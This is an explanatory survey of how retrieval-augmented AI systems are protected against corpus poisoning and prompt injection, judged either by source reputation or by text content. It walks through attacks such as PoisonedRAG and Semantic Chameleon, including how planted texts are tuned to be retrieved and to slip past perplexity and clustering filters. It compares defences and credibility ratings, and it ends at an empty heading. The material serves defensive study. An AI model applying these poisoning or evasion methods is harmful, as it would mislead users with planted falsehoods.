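# Choosing what AI systems retrieve by the reputation of the source or by the content of the text

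## What does it mean to curate a retrieval corpus by source or by content?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do the AI summaries above ordinary search results and many company assistants that answer from internal files. RAG gives a model facts that it never learned in training, but it also lets anyone who can get a text into the fetched documents influence the answer.

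Developers can guard that set in two broad ways. They can judge a text by its source, meaning the reputation of the site, community or author behind it and how well the site or community removes bad posts. Or they can judge the text itself, whoever wrote it.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their retrieval corpus (the set of documents a system can fetch from) was one copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. They showed that replacing this copy updates the system's knowledge without retraining. So the corpus is the easy part of the system to change, for its owner and possibly for other people.

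### One health question, from index to answer

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) uses questions like "Can dupixent treat eczema?" Dupixent is a prescription drug, and the correct answer is yes. The questions come from a public test collection in which assessors had marked web documents as helpful or harmful.

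Indexing happens before anyone asks anything. The system cuts each document into passages; Amirshahi and colleagues used windows of 512 words, with each window sharing 256 words with the next. In the common design, a neural network called an encoder then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues adopted, and their vectors have 768 entries. When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system scores each passage by the dot product of the two:

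sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

That is, it multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Unlike keyword search, this method can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about a "bad guy" and a passage about a "villain". Likewise, a passage that uses the drug's generic name, dupilumab, and the condition's medical name, atopic dermatitis, could match the eczema question without sharing its key terms.

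The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training, and Amirshahi and colleagues kept ten after another model re-sorted the candidates. The system then adds the passages to the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer.

What the similarity score measures depends on how the encoders learned it. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs on questions that each came with one relevant passage p⁺ and several irrelevant ones p⁻, and minimised

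L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

The loss falls only when the relevant passage scores above the irrelevant ones. For three of the five datasets, the "relevant" passage was the top keyword-search result that contained the answer. The formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A passage saying that Dupixent doesn't help with eczema is about as relevant as one saying that it does.

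The encoder's only input is the passage and the title of its article. Put the same paragraph under the same title on a hospital's site and on an anonymous forum, and both copies get the same vector and the same score. An encoder may well pick up a formal tone, but anyone can write in a formal tone. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, make the same point about clinical guidelines and AI-generated posts: if they cover one topic, their vectors can be similar, and a retriever that uses similarity alone has no signal of credibility with which to separate them. (Commercial search engines do add other signals, links between pages among them.)

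The choice of retrieved passages matters a great deal because models do not reliably correct bad ones as they write. Amirshahi and colleagues gave models a single document per question. On 27 general health questions, GPT-5 answered correctly 81.6% of the time with no document and 98.7% with a helpful one. A harmful document written by a person lowered accuracy to 43.4%, and one that a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer lowered it to 2.6%. GPT-5 did better on COVID-19 questions, scoring 80.2% with the human-written harmful document and 31.1% with the model-written one. These are 2025 models, and a single document is the hardest test, since accuracy can stay high when helpful evidence is retrieved alongside harmful documents.

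### Who can add text

In a closed collection, such as a hospital's own guidelines, whoever runs the system decides what goes in. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) write in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that in the typical case the owner knows the sources in advance, few people can write to them, and a question usually triggers one retrieval step. But anyone may have written the text in a closed collection. Lewis and colleagues' closed corpus was a copy of an encyclopedia that the public edits, so any bad edit present when the copy was made stayed in the corpus until the next copy.

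With live web search, anyone who can publish a page that the search engine indexes, or comment on someone else's page, can write text that an AI system might retrieve. Much of this text is user-generated content, which members of the public post or edit on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. An outsider still has to get their text ranked for the particular question.

A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a report with citations. The same public can write to its corpus, but the agent reads more of that corpus. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open agents and counted between 6 and 28 different pages per question. Despite this breadth, the same publicly editable pages kept coming back, and one agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product comparisons. User-generated content made up 17–23% of what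 the three agents retrieved. The topics were ones where people ask each other for advice, so those shares would not hold for the web at large.

The share also varies a lot between products. In the same trial, user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, while OpenAI's agent cited three such pages in 176 reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gap comes from retrieval, later selection or a policy on what to cite.

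### Two kinds of judgement and three places to apply them

Source-level curation judges a document by evidence about its origin that a system can have without reading it, such as its domain, the posting account's record, community votes, or a formal ruling on the site. Content-level curation accepts, rejects or ranks a document by its text. If moving the same words to another site would change the decision, the check is on the source. Guidance for practitioners often mixes the two. RAND's *Data Provenance*, an entry in a security guide, for example, lists citation counts and institutional affiliation alongside topical match as signals of trustworthiness.

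Either kind of judgement can act when documents enter the corpus, when the system ranks them, or when the model writes.

| Point of action | Judging the source | Judging the text |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to the corpus | Allowlist (the only sources a system may use) or blocklist (sources it may not use) | Score each passage and store only those that pass |
| Ranking | Multiply each relevance score by a number for the source | Move passages up or down by a score for their wording or claims |
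| Writing the answer | Weigh claims by where they came from | Compare passages with each other, and ignore commands inside them |

Admission is the bluntest of these, since a document that stays out cannot affect any answer. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (DeMarco, 2026) describes a system that screens medical abstracts by content. DeMarco's firm sells the system. A language model extracts each factual claim and scores it from 0.2 to 1.0 for how specific and checkable it is. The system then adds up the scores and divides by the length of the text. DeMarco acknowledges that a false claim can score 1.0. For example, a claim that cites an invented trial and an invented percentage would score very high.

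Ranking by source can demote documents without removing them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the query by a reliability prior, a number they set in advance for each type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.40 for user-generated text. A forum post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36 and ranks below a journal article with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.57. The post can still reach the model if no better document exists. The method depends on accurate labels, and the researchers point out that an attacker who could label a misleading text "peer-reviewed" would avoid the penalty.

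Some errors arise when the system writes its answer, and no choice of documents will fix them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews from March and April 2026, found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims, and that the quality of the sources was only weakly related to how faithfully the summary reported them.

### What counts as one source

The domain is often far too big a unit to rate, though it is the obvious one on today's web. YouTube, for example, is one domain with millions of authors. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected AI Overviews for health questions in May 2026 and found that in the United States Google cited YouTube more often than the Mayo Clinic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the World Health Organization. Across the countries they studied, the cited YouTube channels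 ranged from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system (53 citations), to The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel (20 citations), and no single rating for youtube.com fits both.

Reddit raises the same difficulty at the level of its communities, which set and enforce many of their own rules. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Corsi and others, who found significantly more moderation by members in highly institutionalised communities, while other communities consistently upvoted low-credibility material. These sites are too prominent for a developer to ignore. *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) reports a study by the marketing-software firm Semrush in which YouTube led the citations in Google's AI Overviews and Reddit dominated ChatGPT's.

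Some defences use a unit even coarser than the domain. *MIRAGE* (2026), a method for protecting long answers from misinformation, assigns trust by simple rules on the web address: 0.90 if it contains "wiki", 0.80 for .gov and .edu, 0.65 for .org, 0.50 for .com and 0.20 if it contains "forum". As written, these rules rate a hobbyist's wiki above the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also give the Cleveland Clinic 0.65 on its .org site but 0.50 on its YouTube channel, even if the same doctors give the same advice on both. *MIRAGE* limits the effect of such ratings by giving trust a minor role, so that it cannot override agreement among several sources.

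Rating smaller units than domains, such as accounts or communities, also has drawbacks. A rating needs a track record, and most accounts have only a few posts, while a domain may have decades of material. New accounts are also easy to create, so an attacker with a bad reputation can start again with a new one. A community's good reputation applies to every comment on its pages, including a new one from a stranger.

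### What an aligned answer is, and three ways to miss it

For retrieval, an aligned answer is truthful, free of outside manipulation and not harmful. An answer can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a reply might correctly say that Dupixent treats eczema, then recommend a cream because its maker planted praise for it. That reply is truthful on the question but still manipulated. Amirshahi and colleagues use "alignment" more narrowly, for whether the answer takes the medically correct side, so their percentages measure only truthfulness.

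Retrieved documents most commonly spoil answers through honest error. Someone who believes that toothpaste cures pimples may write a page saying so, with no thought of AI systems. Jokes can also end up in answers, as when Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Corpus poisoning is the deliberate placement of false or promotional text where a system will retrieve it, in order to change the system's answers. Prompt injection is text in a retrieved document that gives the model an instruction, whereas a poisoned document may only make a claim. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *artificial intelligence prompt injection* advises developers to structure prompts so that the model treats retrieved documents as "data to analyse" and not as commands. One document can do both, but the security field tracks poisoning and injection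 as separate risks. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the 2026 ranking from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, with prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and misinformation seventh.

The distinction matters because a text filter can detect some failures more easily than others. It can often recognise an injected command by its form. A poisoned claim and an honest mistake can be identical word for word, so the filter can catch them only if it can determine that the claim is false. A source check doesn't have to determine this, but it helps against poisoning only where the attacker cannot post on a trusted source.

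### Five tests for a method of curation

An evaluation has to measure accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right on questions with a known answer. Counting how many good documents reached the top k is a weaker substitute, because the system can still make mistakes when it writes the answer.

Resistance to attack needs a finer measure than success or failure. Zhang and colleagues split it into two parts. If E is the event that an altered page reaches the agent, and M the event that the report mentions the planted item, then

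Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

because in their experiments no report mentioned the item unless the page had reached the agent. Curation at admission or ranking works mostly on Pr[E], and care in the writing works on Pr[M | E]. The attacker in a trial should also know about the defence. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave their planted documents truthful, low-reliability labels, and they concede that the design made some success likely.

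Curation reduces coverage when removing material leaves a system unable to answer some questions, or able to answer them only from thinner evidence. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-generated sites for one agent, the number of pages it found per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and it ran no extra searches to compensate. An automated grader's score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers caution that such grades mainly reflect the skill of the model writing the report, so the small drop is poor evidence that readers lost nothing.

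Zhang and colleagues estimate that having a language model screen every retrieved page adds 33–61% to the number of model calls, or 7–11% if it screens only user-generated pages. Looking up a source's rating in a table takes almost no computation during retrieval, but people have to produce the ratings and keep them current.

Fairness between viewpoints is the hardest to measure. A rule is unfair when it excludes a position because of who holds it or where they live, regardless of the evidence. Zha and Chang found that for health questions in English, 48.2% of the sources that Google's AI Overviews cited in Australia were local, compared with 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. They identified local sources by national web suffixes, which would miss a Nigerian hospital with a .com address, so the true gap may be smaller. The local share also varied with language. In South Korea it was 2.7%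 for questions in English and 36.4% for the same questions in Korean. Google produced an overview for about 42% of questions on Traditional Chinese Medicine, compared with roughly 90% for common conditions. Its Chinese rival Baidu answered more of the Traditional Chinese Medicine questions, with more support for the treatments and clearer safety warnings. Whether Google's lower rate reflects bias or caution depends on the evidence for each treatment, so nobody can score fairness without also scoring accuracy.

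## How do poisoned documents change answers, and do text filters catch them?

A poisoned document can change an answer only if the retriever places it among the top k passages for the question and the language model then bases its answer on the document's claim. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and showed that an attacker can meet both with a few short texts. Many later trials of defences reuse the PoisonedRAG attack, so much of the evidence on text filters depends on its assumptions.

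### Getting retrieved and getting believed

The attacker in PoisonedRAG chooses a question in advance, such as who runs OpenAI, and a wrong answer to it. They can add texts to the corpus, but they can't read the rest of it or send questions to the language model. They have the retriever's parameters in the "white-box" version of the attack but don't know the retriever in the "black-box" version. Each planted text has one part that resembles the question, so that the retriever selects it, and another that GPT-4 made up to support the wrong answer.

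Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. The black-box attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 97% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set, and 99% from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. It did so for 91% of questions from MS MARCO, which uses web pages. The attack worked about as well on the 21-million-passage copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues had used. A large corpus does not protect against the attack, because the planted texts only have to rank above the few passages relevant to the same question. The attack succeeded less often, for 52–72% of questions, against an agent that could search several times.

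Some simpler attacks met only one of the two conditions. On Natural Questions, texts that matched the question but made no claim filled all five places and succeeded only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but weren't tuned for the retriever filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the untuned texts succeeded for every question, so an ordinary false article can do as much damage as a tuned one if it's closely on topic.

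The 97% figure comes from a test in which planted texts took 96% of the retrieved places, leaving the model almost nothing true to read. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran the attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with 100 HotpotQA questions. The wrong answer appeared in 96 responses when they planted five texts per question, in 60 when they planted one, and in 17 when they planted none. A single text is much weaker than five but still a serious threat. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that uses only one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

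Planted text can still change newer models' answers. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested five models in 15 scenarios each, giving them retrieved documents that contained harmful security advice. The attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with GPT-5.3, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% with Llama 4, as measured by an automatic match against the planted advice. But a model grading Claude's answers found a safety violation in only 6.7% of them. Claude had often repeated parts of the documents without passing on usable instructions, so the automatic match probably overstates the harm.

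### Looking for odd or repeated text

Perplexity filters assume that poisoned text reads strangely. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of words (strictly, word pieces). Fluent text scores lower than gibberish, so the test suits some earlier attacks, which planted strings of random characters. It does badly against text that GPT-4 wrote. Zou and colleagues found that their planted texts had about the same perplexity as clean ones, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of the clean corpus. They name cl100k_base as the model for the calculation, but it is a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and doesn't assign probabilities. Their conclusion is probably right anyway, because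 an attacker can run the filter too. Thornton kept the perplexity of planted documents below 100, when technical documentation typically scores 50–80.

Zou and colleagues also tried deleting exact duplicates, which had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. Rewording the user's question before the search, so that the planted texts match it less closely, cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

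Clustering can help find planted texts that argue for the same wrong answer in different words, because such texts tend to have similar vectors. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that for 896 of 900 attacked questions, the planted texts were closer to each other, on average, than to the genuine passages. *TrustRAG* (2025) first uses this pattern to remove suspicious groups of passages. The model then compares the remaining passages with information from its training and tries to resolve any conflicts. In one set of tests with Llama-3.1-8B, TrustRAG cut attack success from 93–99% to 2–7%.

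The second stage can keep an answer correct when a single planted text gets past the first. But it works only if the model already has enough information about the subject to detect a conflict, and people use retrieval largely for information the model lacks.

### Taking votes and asking a judge

RobustRAG, a method by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage (or small group of passages) separately and then combines the answers, for instance by keeping the keywords that recur. A false passage can therefore affect only the answer drawn from it or its group. The method relies on accurate passages outnumbering false ones. When Jiao and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-13B with three planted texts, attack success was 20–33%, compared with 68–74% without a defence. With five planted texts, it rose to 62–76%. On GPT-4o, RobustRAG did little better than no defence, and sometimes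 worse. Jiao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but one would expect any voting method to weaken as planted texts are added.

Another option is to ask a language model which passages look reliable. Discern&Answer, by Hong and colleagues, does this before the model answers. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland tested it on Llama-8B with one planted text per question in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), and it lowered attack success by only 3–7 percentage points. Such a judge can use only the passages and its own memory, so it has trouble with the same claims as the model it protects.

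### Three defences from 2026

Dekel and colleagues propose sparse document attention, a defence that doesn't involve judging the text. As a language model reads a prompt, its internal representation of each word draws on the words before it, through a mechanism called attention. A planted passage can therefore distort how the model represents a genuine passage that comes later. Sparse document attention blocks this by letting words in a retrieved passage draw only on the instructions and on earlier words in the same passage. The question and the answer can still draw on everything.

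The experiments tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the 21-million-passage Wikipedia corpus, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The results for Llama-8B on HotpotQA include RAGDefender, a filter that relies on similarities between documents. Each figure is the percentage of responses that contained the attacker's answer.

| Defence | 1 planted text in 5 passages | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
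|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 66 | 82 |
| Language model as judge (Discern&Answer) | 64 | 62 | 77 |
| Similarity filter (RAGDefender) | 70 | 25 | 38 |
| Sparse attention | 41 | 28 | 67 |
| Sparse attention and RAGDefender | 50 | 14 | 26 |

Sparse attention helps most against a single planted text, and the similarity filter, RAGDefender, helps most against several. This makes sense, but RAGDefender's good result against one planted text among ten is harder to explain, because a single planted text has no near-copies for the filter to detect. With ten passages, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

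Sparse attention needs no extra model calls, but it lowers accuracy somewhat. When Dekel and colleagues gave the models only genuine, relevant passages, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 78% to 71%, and the other two models lost 3 and 6 points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised Llama to 92%, but the researchers didn't report results for an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning, so the comparison with the original 78% favours sparse attention. The defence also requires control over the model's attention, so developers who rent a closed model can't use it unless the provider builds it in.

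GuardRAG is a clustering filter with a more careful rule for what to remove. It retrieves ten passages where a standard system would take five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distance between their vectors. Each group gets a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

The filter then deletes the highest-scoring group that has at least three members. Jiao and colleagues tested it with six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-5, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. With five planted texts per question, attack success fell from 23–40% to 0–8% on GPT-4o and from 77–87% to 2–8% on Llama-2-13B. With ReliabilityRAG, which factors in each document's reliability, attacks on Llama-2-13B succeeded 30–48% of the time. The filter makes no model calls of its own. It took 7.7 seconds and 408 tokens per question, including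 the final answer, compared with 12 seconds and 1,476 tokens for RobustRAG.

An attacker who knows about GuardRAG can succeed more often. When Jiao and colleagues optimised planted texts to spread out while still ranking well, 23% of attacks succeeded. The filter is also weak against one or two planted texts, which can't form a large enough group by themselves.

A more basic problem is that GuardRAG treats agreement between texts as a warning sign, even though honest sources also agree with each other. RobustRAG, by contrast, treats agreement as evidence of truth. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, with no attack, GuardRAG's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In another test, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted texts said Montgomery County and four genuine ones said Lehigh County, which is correct. All nine were so similar that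 GuardRAG grouped them together and deleted them, leaving a page of apartment listings. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory. GuardRAG could often delete genuine texts on the live web, where many sites rewrite the same press release or agency report.

Thornton's proposal changes the retriever. Hybrid retrieval adds a keyword score to the vector score:

score = α · vector score + (1 − α) · keyword score

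Before combining the vector and keyword scores, the system rescales both to run from 0 to 1. Thornton planted pairs of documents in a corpus of 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and optimised them so that their vectors were close to the target question's. With vector search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks. With hybrid search, this happened in none of the attacks, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Documents close to the question in vector space often lacked its exact words, so the keyword score lowered their rank.

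This defence is much weaker than the zero makes it look. When Thornton optimised the documents for both scores, both documents were retrieved in all 25 trials, though from a sample of only 2,000 posts, where they had less competition. The paper's abstract gives this stronger attack a success rate of 20–44%, because there an attack succeeds only if the documents also stay out of the results for ordinary questions. On that stricter measure, the original attack on vector search succeeded 6% of the time, so the 20–44% isn't comparable with the 38%.

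On a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search let every poisoned pair through. Thornton still counts those attacks as failures because the documents also turned up for ordinary questions, which is arguably worse for users. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts would probably get past a keyword score too, because they share the question's wording. Hybrid search is still easy to adopt, and many systems already use it for better results. Thornton didn't measure how the recommended settings affect the quality of ordinary searches.

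### What the attack success rate hides

Most of these trials count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. Dahal and Xiong show how misleading this can be. They saved four replies to every question: with and without planted texts, and with and without a defence. Let P be the share of attacked questions where the defence removes the wrong answer, and J the share where the wrong answer appears only when the defence is on. The net benefit is

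N = P − J

Comparing attack success before and after a defence shows the net change, but not how many replies changed in each direction. With one planted text on HotpotQA, a version of TrustRAG removed the wrong answer from 20 replies and introduced it in 20 others, so the number of replies with the wrong answer stayed at 60 out of 100.

On that evidence TrustRAG looks useless. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 replies that had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 removals, but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply endorsed the wrong answer. These are the counts for HotpotQA, out of 100:

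| Defence | 1 planted text: mentions | 1 planted text: endorses | 5 planted texts: mentions | 5 planted texts: endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 96 | 77 |
| RobustRAG (adapted) | 60 | 34 | 91 | 58 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 94 | 76 |
| TrustRAG (adapted) | 60 | 11 | 32 | 9 |

TrustRAG is clearly the best of the four when mentions don't count. The judge left 6–19 replies in each group undecided. When it did decide, it agreed with human readers in 64 of 69 cases. Dahal and Xiong adapted both published methods to a common set-up, so the original systems may perform differently.

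The easiest defence is a warning in the prompt, but telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the wrong answer from 35 to 61 with one planted text. Jiao and colleagues got a similar result with InstructRAG, which asks the model to reason about which passages to trust. On GPT-4o with five planted texts, accuracy fell from 63–73% without a defence to 14–24% with InstructRAG. Neither group establishes why, but developers shouldn't assume that telling a model to be careful can't do harm.

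A defence can also damage answers when nobody is attacking. With only genuine passages, the adapted TrustRAG raised the number of replies containing the attacker's answer from 17 to 29 on HotpotQA and from 2 to 11 on Natural Questions. Some of these may be harmless mentions, since TrustRAG's replies were long (a median of about 170 words). Dahal and Xiong tried to measure correctness directly on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, but the judge couldn't decide on 147 of TrustRAG's replies. It marked 29 of the remaining 53 as correct, compared with 87 of 120 without a defence. The defence could make answers much worse for ordinary users, but these figures don't establish whether it does.

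A detector that works against one size of attack may fail against another. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for an unusual pattern in the retrieval scores, such as one passage scoring far above the rest. With one planted text on HotpotQA, the best detectors flagged 59 of the 60 attacks that had worked. With five, they flagged none of 96, because the planted texts filled all the places in the retrieved results and had similar scores. Clustering is weaker when there are few planted texts, so a developer using either method needs to know how many texts an attacker could plant.

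### When the text gives nothing away

Text filters look for strange wording, a group of near-copies, or a conflict with other passages or with the model's memory. The argument against relying on them is right when a poisoned page shows none of these signs. Suppose that a small company launches a water filter, and the only page about it claims that it removes lead, citing a laboratory test that never took place. The page is well written, so its perplexity is normal, and it has no near-copies. There are no other passages to outvote it, and the model has no information about the product. Sparse attention doesn't help either, because there is no genuine passage to protect.

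The published trials can't show how common such cases are. They mostly use questions with short, known answers, and often a corpus drawn from Wikipedia, so there is usually a true passage that contradicts the false one, which favours the filters. Dekel and colleagues found that on Natural Questions, with sparse attention on, planted texts close to the genuine passages in vector space succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 15% for distant ones. A false text that resembles the true ones is both harder to separate from them and more effective. Zhang and colleagues tested text filters on forum comments, which are another hard case.

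*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) concludes that paraphrasing, perplexity filters and consistency checks remain ineffective against poisoned documents, and calls for systems to verify where documents come from. That judgment is fair for perplexity filters but would be too harsh if applied to clustering, which has since done well against attackers who plant several similar texts.

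Unlike source ratings, content checks can also work on pages from unknown sources and catch a trusted source's mistakes. The first ability matters because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, nobody can vet every document in a large corpus that keeps changing. As an example of the second, suppose a bad edit on Wikipedia puts Macungie in Montgomery County, while three local sites correctly say Lehigh County. A system that favours Wikipedia would rank the error first, but one that compares the passages would at least detect the disagreement.

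A model that detects a disagreement between passages still has to decide which side is right. It may be able to answer from its training, but then it had little need for the documents. It can count the passages on each side, but an attacker may be able to write more of them. If neither method works, the system has to check who wrote each passage and whether they have been right before.

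## Which signs of reputation exist, and do they track accuracy?

A developer can use four kinds of record to find out whether a source has been right before. Professional raters grade news sites, ordinary readers answer surveys about which outlets they trust, users of a site vote on each other's posts, and moderators remove posts that break the rules. Scores computed from links between pages and Wikipedia editors' rulings on sources are also long-standing signs of reputation. Only some of the people behind these signs are trying to judge accuracy, and none checks every article.

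### Professional ratings of news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores each one from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* treats sites scoring below 60 as unreliable, which is the usual cut-off. Media Bias/Fact Check is a US website where volunteers grade outlets on factual reporting and political bias, and describe each one's history, ownership and failed fact checks. Both measure good practice as well as accuracy, so an outlet could lose points with NewsGuard for mixing news and opinion without publishing anything false.

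NewsGuard says its *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, combined existing ratings into its *Consensus Credibility Scores* for 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. Although these lists are long for news, they cover only a small part of the web, where many useful pages come from hospitals, manufacturers and hobbyists. *From Questions to Trust Reports*, by Alwasiak, Nnolim and colleagues, describes a retrieval system that looked up each domain in a set of news ratings and gave it a score of 0 if it wasn't there. A good hospital missing from the ratings would get the same score as Natural News, the lowest-rated site in the set.

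In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Lin, Lasser and colleagues compiled that list from six sets of expert ratings. The sets used different scales and criteria, so the researchers first checked whether the sets agreed. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then estimated the missing ratings and extracted the component the sets had most in common, which explained 68% of the variation. This gave a single score for each of 11,520 domains.

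Here are four of those domains, with 0 as the worst rating and 1 as the best:

| Domain | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| What Does It Mean | 0.11 | not rated | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Experts who agree on the order of outlets can still disagree about which ones to exclude. If a developer applied NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 out of 100 to the other sets of ratings, the fact-checkers' ratings would exclude the Chicago Tribune and Ad Fontes Media's would admit Fox News. Lin and colleagues found that 80% of the domains that fact-checkers had rated fell below that cut-off, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes Media's. This is partly because the fact-checkers mostly rated bad sites. A blocklist can also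 give an unreliable site a high score. The site What Does It Mean gets the top mark from the Iffy index, one of the six sets, because Iffy lists only unreliable sites and had not listed this one.

Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Lin and colleagues reasonably argue that experts using different criteria would be unlikely to agree unless the differences between outlets were real. But raters may rely on the same fact-checks or have the same blind spots, and the researchers acknowledge that a bias common to all six sets of ratings would remain in the combined score. A direct test would check the claims in randomly chosen articles from each domain. Their comparison doesn't do this, so it supports using the ratings to judge how experts see an outlet, but provides only indirect evidence of how often the outlet is wrong.

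Ratings go out of date when sites disappear or when outlets change but keep their names. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tried to remove dead sites from the 11,520 by keeping only those on a list of the web's 5.5 million most popular sites. This left 7,523, though some of the sites removed were presumably alive but obscure. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, used ratings from as far back as 2019. They cite earlier research that an outlet's factual quality rarely changes, but add that this may not hold after a change of owner or editor, which is when a developer would most want a new rating.

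### Asking ordinary readers

Surveys of the public are cheaper than expert reviews and can produce similar ratings. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked two groups of about 1,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. The sources were mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that publish invented stories. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. The public also rated every mainstream outlet above every site in the other two groups, except for Salon in the first survey.

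Much of that agreement comes from easy cases. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) quotes the researchers' caveat that both groups gave very low ratings to the hyperpartisan and invented-news sites but disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. A retrieval system could therefore use a survey to demote the worst sites, but not to decide between two newspapers.

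The parties also differed in how they rated outlets. According to MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*, Democrats gave mainstream outlets an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 and Republicans gave them 2.3, while both gave hyperpartisan sites 1.8. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found a much wider split in newer polling on 27 US outlets. The correlation between trust and Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for Independents and −0.47 for Republicans. The Republican figure was not statistically significant, but it is no sign of agreement. Critics could read this as evidence that the experts lean left. Pennycook and Rand's data count somewhat against that reading, because Republicans also distinguished less between mainstream outlets and sites that publish made-up stories, and Pennycook and Rand found that political slant could not fully explain the difference. Still,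 a survey's results depend on who answers and on how the people running it choose to weight the answers.

Facebook planned in 2018 to count trust ratings only from readers familiar with the outlet. Pennycook and Rand found that excluding other readers made the crowd's judgement much worse, since the people who know a site that invents stories are mostly the people who like it. Those other readers distrusted sources they didn't know, which was usually right for the 60 sources in the study. It would be wrong for a good specialist journal or a small local paper, so in a survey of the general public, obscurity may lower a source's rating as much as inaccuracy does.

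### Asking a language model

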